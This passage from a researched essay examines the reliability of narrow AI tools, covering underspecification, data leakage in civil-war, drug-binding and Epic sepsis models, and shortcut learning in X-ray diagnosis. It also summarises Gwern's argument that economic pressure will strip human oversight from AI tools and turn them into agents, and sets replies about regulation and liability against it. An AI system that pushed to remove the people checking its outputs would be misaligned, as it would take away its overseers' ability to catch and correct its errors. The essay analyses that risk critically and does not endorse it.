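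The effect of changing the random seed varies even within one field. When *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) retrained four chest X-ray models with new seeds, two barely changed, while the most sensitive had a standard deviation of 0.014 in AUROC. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of brain-tumour outlining, found that the seed mattered as much as the choice between two systems when outlining the tumour's core, but far less when outlining the whole tumour.

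Even small effects from the random seed can make it hard to tell which model is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in which the seed shifted each model's score by about one percentage point. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in accuracy left more than a 5% chance that the apparent winner was no better. They estimated seed variation from small datasets, so the risk may be lower with large ones.

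Underspecification is therefore a common fault, but how serious it is depends on the data and the task. The critics' case is strong when a developer trains and tests a tool on data from one source, then sells it for use elsewhere. It is weaker when a tool has passed tests in many places, although individual patients may still get answers that depend on chance.

### Safety outside the model

Critics who look at the whole arrangement could accept all these results and still think that better models would solve only part of the problem. For example, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen points out that countless drivers follow the suggestions of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, and that this changes the traffic. Although the program only displays routes, if each driver takes the one that looks fastest, all of them may end up with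 longer journeys, which none of them chose.

Human review offers less protection than it seems to. Gwern cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to its user. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it. Even a correct sepsis alarm achieves little if hospital staff have stopped answering alarms.

Research institutions can produce bad science with a useful tool. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue this in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Their example is a pair of papers published in *Nature* in December 2023, which reported 2.2 million new materials found with AI and 41 that robots had made. Critics soon showed that most of the 41 were misidentified or already known. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly blame hype, because researchers who expect too much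 of AI keep adjusting a model that does badly and readily believe one that does well. The two use AI tools themselves but object to how scientists use them, and a narrower model would not correct those habits.

### From tool to agent

If safety depends on a person deciding whether to act on the tool's output, it lasts only as long as that person keeps that role. Gwern argues that economic pressure will remove them from it.

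The argument starts from the premise that customers value a system that delivers a result more than one that recommends how to get it. A driver wants directions only as a means of arriving, and an investor wants profit more than advice about which share to buy.

The person who reads each recommendation also slows the process down. If that person takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

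$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Gwern applies it to high-speed trading. If human oversight takes half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As programs improve, people account for more of the remaining delay, so firms gain more by removing people from the process.

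Meanwhile, the person becomes less useful as a check. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Once people introduce more errors than they correct, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep them involved.

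Competition completes the economic argument. Some firms or armies will let their systems act, and the others will have to follow or fall behind.

Gwern adds that agents will be better at prediction itself. A system that chooses which examples to study, how long to compute and what new data to collect can learn more than one that works from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except report its answer.

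The proof is valid under its assumptions, but it compares the best that each system could do and ignores the harm from mistakes along the way. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include attention mechanisms, which let a network give more weight to some parts of its input. A weather model with such a mechanism still only returns a forecast, so it remains a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep people checking the model's work. If a laboratory needs three weeks to make and test a molecule, a chemist who spends an hour checking the model's proposal adds little delay. The pressure to remove human checks is strongest where the machine can carry out its own recommendation within seconds, as in trading, and where there are too few people to watch it.

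Gwern accepts that legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. He also points readers to Drexler, who expects narrow tools to win economically.

The reply has some support in medicine. D'Amour and Heller note that American and European rules for medical devices already cover risk management, clinical validation and outside review. Frohnapfel (2026) argues in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that reporting how often equally accurate models give conflicting predictions could help developers meet the accuracy provisions of the European Union's AI Act. Such reports would identify individuals whose predictions depend on the choice of model, which gives a hospital a reason to keep someone who can review those cases.

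Liability could also discourage hospitals from letting these tools act on their own. A hospital that lets a sepsis score trigger antibiotic orders saves some of its doctors' time. If it also has to pay for the harm done by wrong orders, that expense may outweigh the saving.

It is easier to legally require a doctor's signature than to require the doctor to think before signing. Gwern describes how staff shortages in the American drone programme have threatened to make human control a formality. The reply is probably strongest in medicine, where regulators can keep a product off the market. It is much weaker in war, where the government that would have to restrain the system is also the one buying it.

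### Faults that people can repair

Neither group of critics claims that a failing narrow tool will resist correction or shutdown. A sepsis score does not hide its errors to stay in use, and a hospital can switch it off.

People can often find the fault and repair it. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney-injury model, its test accuracy did not fall. They also propose adding constraints to training to make models with the intended behaviour more likely. Lockfisch and colleagues ran several models together and gave an answer only when all of them agreed. This usually made the answers more accurate and consistent, but it left some patients for a human expert. It also could not catch errors that all the models shared, and the chest X-ray models shared quite a few.

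Boumeshed and colleagues used labelled images from the new collection to adjust the cut-off points between grades, which raised their main model's agreement score from 0.455 to 0.583. A separate adjustment for referral raised the share of serious cases the model caught from 35% to about 68%, but specificity fell from about 97% to 78%. Such repairs are limited because moving a threshold cannot restore information that the model never extracted from the image.

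Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about individual errors too. Other researchers can rerun an analysis if they have its code and data, and most mistakes are avoidable once people know what to look for. Institutions are often the obstacle. Journals almost never retract faulty papers, and after a failed replication, only 3% of the articles that cite the original also cite the replication. Hospitals can also be slow, as the continued use of the first Epic sepsis model shows.

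### Where the sides part

Defenders and critics agree that narrow tools make mistakes and that people can correct them. They disagree on five points, and evidence can help settle each of them.

- Defenders who rely on testing need test scores that people can believe. Critics reply that a score on familiar data cannot distinguish a sound model from a lucky one, and that data leakage may have inflated the score in the first place.
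- A clear objective may or may not teach the intended task. Defenders see it as a safeguard against unwanted behaviour, while critics expect shortcut learning wherever an easier feature, such as the hour of a blood test, fits the data equally well.
- Karnofsky's tool shows its user the alternatives and their scores, which helps only if those scores reveal when the tool is out of its depth. Boumeshed and colleagues' main model put 86% of the unfamiliar eye images in the healthiest grade, although only 58% belonged there.
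- The sides measure harm differently. Aguirre and Tegmark mainly fear losing control of a machine, and narrow tools look mild by comparison. Critics count missed diagnoses in hundreds of hospitals, and they worry about what people, or AI agents operating biological tools, could do with correct predictions.
- People also disagree about what justifies relying on a tool. A long record of success in many places may be enough for some users, while others want to know how the model reaches its answers or who will answer for its mistakes.

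## Whether a high test score shows that a tool works

A tool with a good test score may not do well in use, although people who defend narrow tools because engineers can test them assume that it will. One reason is underspecification, since models with equal scores can behave differently in use. A more basic reason is data leakage, which makes the score itself too high. Leakage happens when training or testing includes information that would be unavailable in real use.

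### How information leaks

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types of leakage, which they sort into three groups.

In the simplest group, developers fail to keep training cases apart from test cases. They may have no separate test set, which is like examining students on the questions they practised with. More often, they mix the two while preparing the data. Suppose a team has the records of 1,000 patients, only 50 of whom are ill. The team makes ten copies of each ill patient's record to balance the data, then randomly picks a fifth of all the records for testing. Almost every ill patient in the test set now has copies in the training set, so a model can recognise those patients without learning anything about the illness.

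Filling in missing values can cause a subtler leak. If the team replaces each missing blood pressure with an estimate calculated from all 1,000 patients, the training data will contain a little information about the test patients.

Leakage can also come from an input that the model shouldn't have. In one study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Anyone taking those drugs has almost certainly been diagnosed already, and the information doesn't exist yet for a new patient. No statistical check can reliably find this kind of leak, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether each input would be available and still useful when the tool makes its prediction.

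In the remaining group, the test cases differ from the cases that the researchers make claims about. In one study, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but their test set included other images of the patients the model had trained on. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Developers can also test a forecasting model on years before those in its training data, so the model has in effect learned from the future. The autism example stretches the ordinary meaning of "leakage", because no information passed from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count such cases as leakage, but they do so because these cases inflate scores in the same way.

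A 2023 survey found 22 reviews, across 17 fields, that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In one review of research on predicting court decisions and other legal questions, 156 of 171 papers had this problem.

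The totals don't measure what share of all machine-learning research is affected, because they depend on which fields someone has checked. They are probably too low even for those fields, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The list includes careful researchers too, and Narayanan says errors have undermined the results of several of his own projects.

### Predicting civil wars

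Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field, civil war prediction, in detail. Political scientists had begun to use complex machine-learning models to make these predictions from facts about each country, such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Several papers reported that these models did far better than logistic regression, the much simpler method the field had used for decades.

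Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, the lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

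It is probably no coincidence that the errors were in the papers with the most impressive results. Leakage raised the scores of the simple models too, but a complex model can fit a misleading pattern more closely, so it gains more from a leak. Leakage can therefore change which method looks best, as well as making every method look better than it is. Another likely reason is that journal editors favor striking results, and all four papers appeared in leading journals.

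A score may be unreliable even without leakage. Nine of the 12 papers did not measure how much of the difference between models could be due to chance. In one of them, the test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUROC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a form to help researchers catch leaks, with 21 questions about how a team separated its data, chose its inputs and selected its test cases. The form would have exposed the errors in all four papers. But a reader can check the answers only with the code and data, and according to Princeton University's site, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

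### Predicting how tightly drugs bind

Structural biology has a well-documented case. Drug designers want to predict how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. They express the strength of binding as

$$pK=-\log_{10}K$$

where *K* is, roughly, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein. A difference of one unit in *pK* is a tenfold difference in *K*. Developers usually train their models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 complexes, meaning proteins with molecules bound to them. They then report how well the models do on a benchmark called CASF, whose 2016 version has 285 complexes.

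In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every test complex with every training complex. They counted two complexes as a close match if the proteins had nearly the same shape, the small molecules were similar and sat in a similar position, and the measured *pK* values differed by no more than one. They found nearly 600 such pairs, which involved 49% of the test complexes.

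To see how much this could help a model, the researchers wrote a program that learns nothing about binding. For each test complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and predicts the average of their labels. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship, and its errors were comparable to those of some published neural networks. A version that compared only the small molecules and ignored the proteins had almost the same correlation, 0.707.

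Graber and colleagues then made a cleaned training set called CleanSplit. They removed about 12% of the training complexes by taking out those that resembled test complexes and thinning out near-duplicates within the training data. They retrained two published models, Pafnucy and GenScore, and their own new model, GEMS. The table shows typical errors (root-mean-square error) on the 2016 benchmark, in *pK* units.

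| Model | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without any protein information | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Pafnucy's accuracy fell the most. With the original data, it had the lowest error of any model tested on the full benchmark, and its predictions of *K* were typically off by a factor of about 11. With the cleaned data, they were off by a factor of about 30, not much better than the lookup program's. GenScore's accuracy fell much less, and its error with the cleaned data was 1.36. Leakage therefore explains much of Pafnucy's success but less of GenScore's.

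On the 144 test complexes that had no close twin even in the original data, GEMS had an error of 1.48 after training on the original data and 1.37 after training on the cleaned data, even though the cleaned set was smaller. This is the strongest evidence against the explanation that models do worse after cleaning simply because they have fewer training examples. It seems that the duplicates led the model to memorise complexes and that removing them helped it learn something more general.

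In the oddest row, GEMS was given no information about the protein, so it couldn't have been predicting how a molecule fits it. Yet with the original training data, it had a lower error than AutoDock Vina, a widely used traditional program. With the cleaned data, its error rose to 1.57.

GEMS's own result calls for some caution. It also did much worse when the team first trained it on the cleaned data, and recovered only after they reworked its design and added information from language models trained on proteins and molecules. If the team used benchmark scores to guide those changes, a little information about the test influenced the model. GEMS did reasonably well on a separate benchmark of unfamiliar complexes, which makes this less of a worry.

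Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain more of the leading models but found it practically impossible, because the developers had not released the training code, the instructions or the data. Nobody outside those teams can tell how much the other published scores depend on test cases that closely resemble the training data. This similarity is also a concern with co-folding models.

### Epic's first sepsis model

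Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of three health-care organisations, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63. According to the university, the model raised an alarm for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis.

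Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was correct 63% of the time, but AUROC doesn't measure how often a model is correct. A model that never raised an alarm would be correct for the more than 90% of patients who don't have sepsis, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Epic disputed the study. Healthcare Innovation reported that the company said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A lower threshold does produce more false alarms, but it can't explain the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Michigan's hospital raised an alarm at a score of 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended.

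Singh did not think Epic's calculations were wrong. The Michigan team had used a clinical definition of sepsis instead of Epic's billing codes, so the disagreement over the score was largely about what the model was supposed to predict.

Three years later another Michigan team tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). They used 77,582 hospital stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier and earlier cut-offs. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

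| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes predictions made after the patient had developed sepsis, when they were no longer useful. The 0.62 is a weaker test of early warning than it appears, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria. At 0.47, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Since 4.9% of patients had sepsis, picking patients at random would also have been right about 5% of the time.

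A hypothetical case shows how the 0.62 could be misleading. A patient's score is 3 at eight in the morning. At nine, a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. By ten, her score has risen to 12, partly because the antibiotics are now in her record, and at eleven she meets the criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before eleven will credit the model with an hour's warning, even though the doctor acted before the alarm went off.

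Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The model's inputs included signs that a clinician had already recognised the condition it was meant to predict. Predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs has the same fault, but here it is harder to notice, because antibiotics are normal in a hospital record and the model does receive them in real use. Epic's choice of label made the problem worse, because when sepsis is defined as beginning when a clinician intervenes, evidence of an intervention is an excellent predictor of it. Jenna Wiens, who helped lead the study, told the university that the health data may encode clinicians' suspicion "perhaps unintentionally", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

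Label leakage is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a model also has less data early in a hospital stay. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early. The simple model's 0.51 also suggests that removing antibiotics from the inputs would not alone have fixed Epic's model.

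The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before treatment to a coin toss. That finding comes from a single hospital, but studies elsewhere support the weaker result of about 0.62. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

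### The second version

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out. This second version combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the clinical Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Its inputs include medications and procedures, so it still uses some information about what clinicians do.

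Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis tool on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. The researchers set the threshold for each health system so that the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
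| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The second version's AUROC drops by at most 0.03 between the two columns, a comparison that the first version failed badly. The second version's correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. The second version did better at every site and every threshold.

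Most of its alarms are still false. The figure for Michigan follows from three numbers: 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, the alarm caught 60% of them, and its specificity was 83%, so it went off for 17% of the patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value is

$$\frac{0.60\times0.041}{0.60\times0.041+0.17\times0.959}=\frac{0.0246}{0.0246+0.1630}\approx0.13$$

Among 1,000 patients, about 25 alarms would be correct and 163 would be false. At MetroHealth sepsis was less than half as common, which alone would make the alarms less reliable. But specificity there was 96%, so only about 39 patients in 1,000 had a false alarm, and a larger share of the alarms were correct. When a condition is rare, a tool with an AUROC of 0.82 can still be wrong in seven of every eight alarms.

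The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, because such scores are unreliable. It therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the alarm catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alarm.

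A more serious limit is that Sepsis-3 leaves out patients whom doctors never test and treat. The new model can therefore predict, hours ahead, which patients doctors will suspect and treat, which is useful if it leads to earlier treatment. But the test can't show whether the model would find patients whose sepsis doctors would have missed altogether.

### One model, several scores

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Clinicians could not see the scores, so alarms could not have influenced the labels, whereas they might have in the four-system study.

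The team tested the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis, under which the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to rate hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition meant for public-health statistics. Although the AUROC was highest under the government's definition, 6.8% of alarms were correct under it, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. This is partly because fewer patients meet the government's definition.

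The mix of patients matters as much as the definition. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Both figures are correct and no information has leaked, but the lower one applies to the patients a ward doctor treats.

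Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that had revealed the first version's weakness. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, although another measure, which averages the share of correct alarms over different thresholds, rose. They conclude that there was no significant decline on any definition, but their results are more mixed than that. The new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion than the old one did, though perhaps more than their conclusion suggests.

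*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between two ways of scoring. The study tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned it to their own patients. When scored once per patient, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alarms for every correct one. When its predictions were scored hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one.

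They argue that the per-patient method is biased. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but the median length of those stays is under five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. An evaluator can choose the eight-hour window only after learning when sepsis began, which a nurse looking at an alarm doesn't know.

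Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alarms for a patient to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later correct one. A model's score in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to how well the alarm system that a hospital builds around it will work.

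### Whether patients do better

Even an accurate alarm might not change anyone's treatment. Epic responded to the 2024 Michigan study by saying that other organisations had used the same first version of its model with good results. It told Becker's Hospital Review that the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and that patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alarm. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes. If an alarm makes staff more alert to sepsis, they will record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if the alarm saves no lives. Studies have also had different results on whether patients receive antibiotics sooner, and Kamran and colleagues cite one that found no improvement.

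A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids the problem with recorded cases by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 encounters in one health system, including 14,254 from the four months after clinicians began seeing Epic's scores. The researchers trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the alarms. With the alarms, mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82% without them. Fewer patients than expected received antibiotics (43.5% against 47.0%), which is evidence against the worry that false alarms lead to overtreatment.

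The effect on mortality is almost too large to believe, at a third of all expected deaths in hospital. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so if the health system was typical, the alarm would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Something else probably also changed, such as the mix of patients or other aspects of care. The estimate also depends on prediction models trained on one period and applied to the next, and these can fail in the same ways as the sepsis model. The study is encouraging, but a randomised trial would be much better evidence.

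### Finding the fault and fixing it

Epic's model had one task and produced one number, yet people misjudged it for years. Hospitals began using it in 2018. The first Michigan study appeared three years later, and nearly six years passed before anyone published a test of whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors did. The clear task may have contributed to the delay. "Predict sepsis" sounds so definite that people can easily overlook that someone has to choose when sepsis begins and which scores to count.

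The narrow task made the fault much easier to find once someone looked. Every score and order had a recorded time, so Kamran and colleagues could move the cut-off and see the AUROC fall. Graber and colleagues could search for very similar complexes because every complex in the benchmark had a known structure and a measured label. Similar checks would be far harder to run on a chatbot that doctors consult about anything.

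Access to the models was just as important. The Michigan teams could test a proprietary model because their hospital used it and had stored its scores. Outsiders had no such access to most of the drug-binding models, although predicting drug binding was an equally narrow task.

Epic also repaired the model. Unlike its figures for the first version, the company's figures for the second, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in one account and 0.84 to 0.88 in another, are close to what independent teams have found. Epic had started on the replacement before the Michigan results came out, so public criticism can't be the only reason for the improvement.

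When the meta-analysis appeared in 2026, Epic said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered older models, and that it already advises customers to validate and adjust its tools locally. Both points are fair, but the advice leaves each hospital to find out for itself whether a tool's reported score applies to its own patients. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking.

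## Whether a clear objective teaches the intended task

Even a score free of data leakage can reward something other than the intended task. A diagnostic model, for example, may predict the label from a cue unrelated to the illness (shortcut learning). The label may also be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, so that even a perfect prediction of it misleads. Or a search for the highest score may turn up cases where the score is wrong. All three failures can occur when the objective is clear, and none requires a model with goals.

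### Why training favours an easy cue

Suppose developers train a model to recognise pneumonia on X-rays, and every image contains two cues. A faint shadow in the lung always matches the label. A bright metal marker in the corner, which radiologists use to distinguish left from right, matches the label in a share *α* of the images, because the hospital with more pneumonia cases uses its own style of marker. The shadow has the value +*b* or −*b* and the marker has the value +*a* or −*a*, where *a* and *b* measure how much each cue stands out. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results.

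Suppose the weights start at zero and the objective is the same kind as in Epic's first sepsis model, without the penalty. The first training step then changes each weight in proportion to how well its cue lines up with the label on average, which is *a*(2*α* − 1) for the marker and *b* for the shadow. A cue's influence on the prediction is its weight times its strength, so the marker takes the lead if

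$$a^2(2\alpha-1)>b^2$$

If the marker stands out three times as strongly as the shadow and matches the label in 90% of images, its influence grows about seven times as fast as the shadow's, even though the shadow is more reliable. Once the model classifies images correctly using the marker, it learns about the shadow more slowly, because an image it already gets right with 99% confidence changes the weights only a fiftieth as much as one on which it is undecided.

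*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of this form for a simplified neural network. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) adds that noise matters. Early in training, a small network's output can depend almost entirely on the cleaner cue, even when the noisier cue predicts the label better.

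In the two-cue example, training on images with a misleading marker keeps correcting the model, and very long training would eventually shift its reliance to the shadow. If the marker matched the label in every training image, there would be no such correction. Larger networks seem to correct themselves less fully. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that they keep the easy feature in their internal representation even after they have learned the intended one well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), nonlinear models were more biased towards easily available features than linear ones, and the bias grew with the number of layers.

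### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its pneumonia labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

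A model trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. However, its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Models trained on only one hospital's images did about as well at that hospital, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Combining the data therefore did not make the model better at telling which patients within a hospital had pneumonia. It scored higher on the combined test because many of the comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital helps a great deal in those comparisons.

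A program that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient shows how much. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. If ties count as half, the program's AUROC is

$$\frac{1+0.91-0.20}{2}\approx0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. They also showed that, for images from these two sources, a network could recognise the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. The metal markers made this easy, but about 36 of the 49 regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

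Here the model that used the hospital as a shortcut had the higher test score, so a developer selecting by test score would have chosen it. This goes further than underspecification, in which different models score equally well on the available data.

To check the cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each source. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those patients were divided between the two sources.

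| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the same two sources | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the lowest score on familiar hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, although the Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The original combined model scored 0.815 in Indiana, above both models trained at a single source, so combining the data did no obvious harm. But its score of 0.931 on familiar hospitals was misleading, because it scored far lower elsewhere.

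Training and using a model at a single hospital might not solve the problem. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

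### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most hospitals had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so the teams took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore also separated the positive cases from the negative ones.

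DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this arrangement with 408 positive X-rays that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, in which the positive and negative images came from similar sources. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. When models were tested on the dataset they hadn't been trained on, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The team says the models lost half of their performance, which is about right if measured from 0.5, the score for guessing.

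The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This suggests that the drop didn't occur only because published X-rays tend to show severe disease. Simpler models had the same problem.

In one X-ray from a patient without COVID-19, the team then replaced the left–right marker with one from a positive image, and the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The reverse swap left a positive image's predicted probability at about 99%, so the marker was only one of several cues, which also included the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The models also seem to have learned something about the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to real signs of disease.

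These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Knees, beer and refried beans

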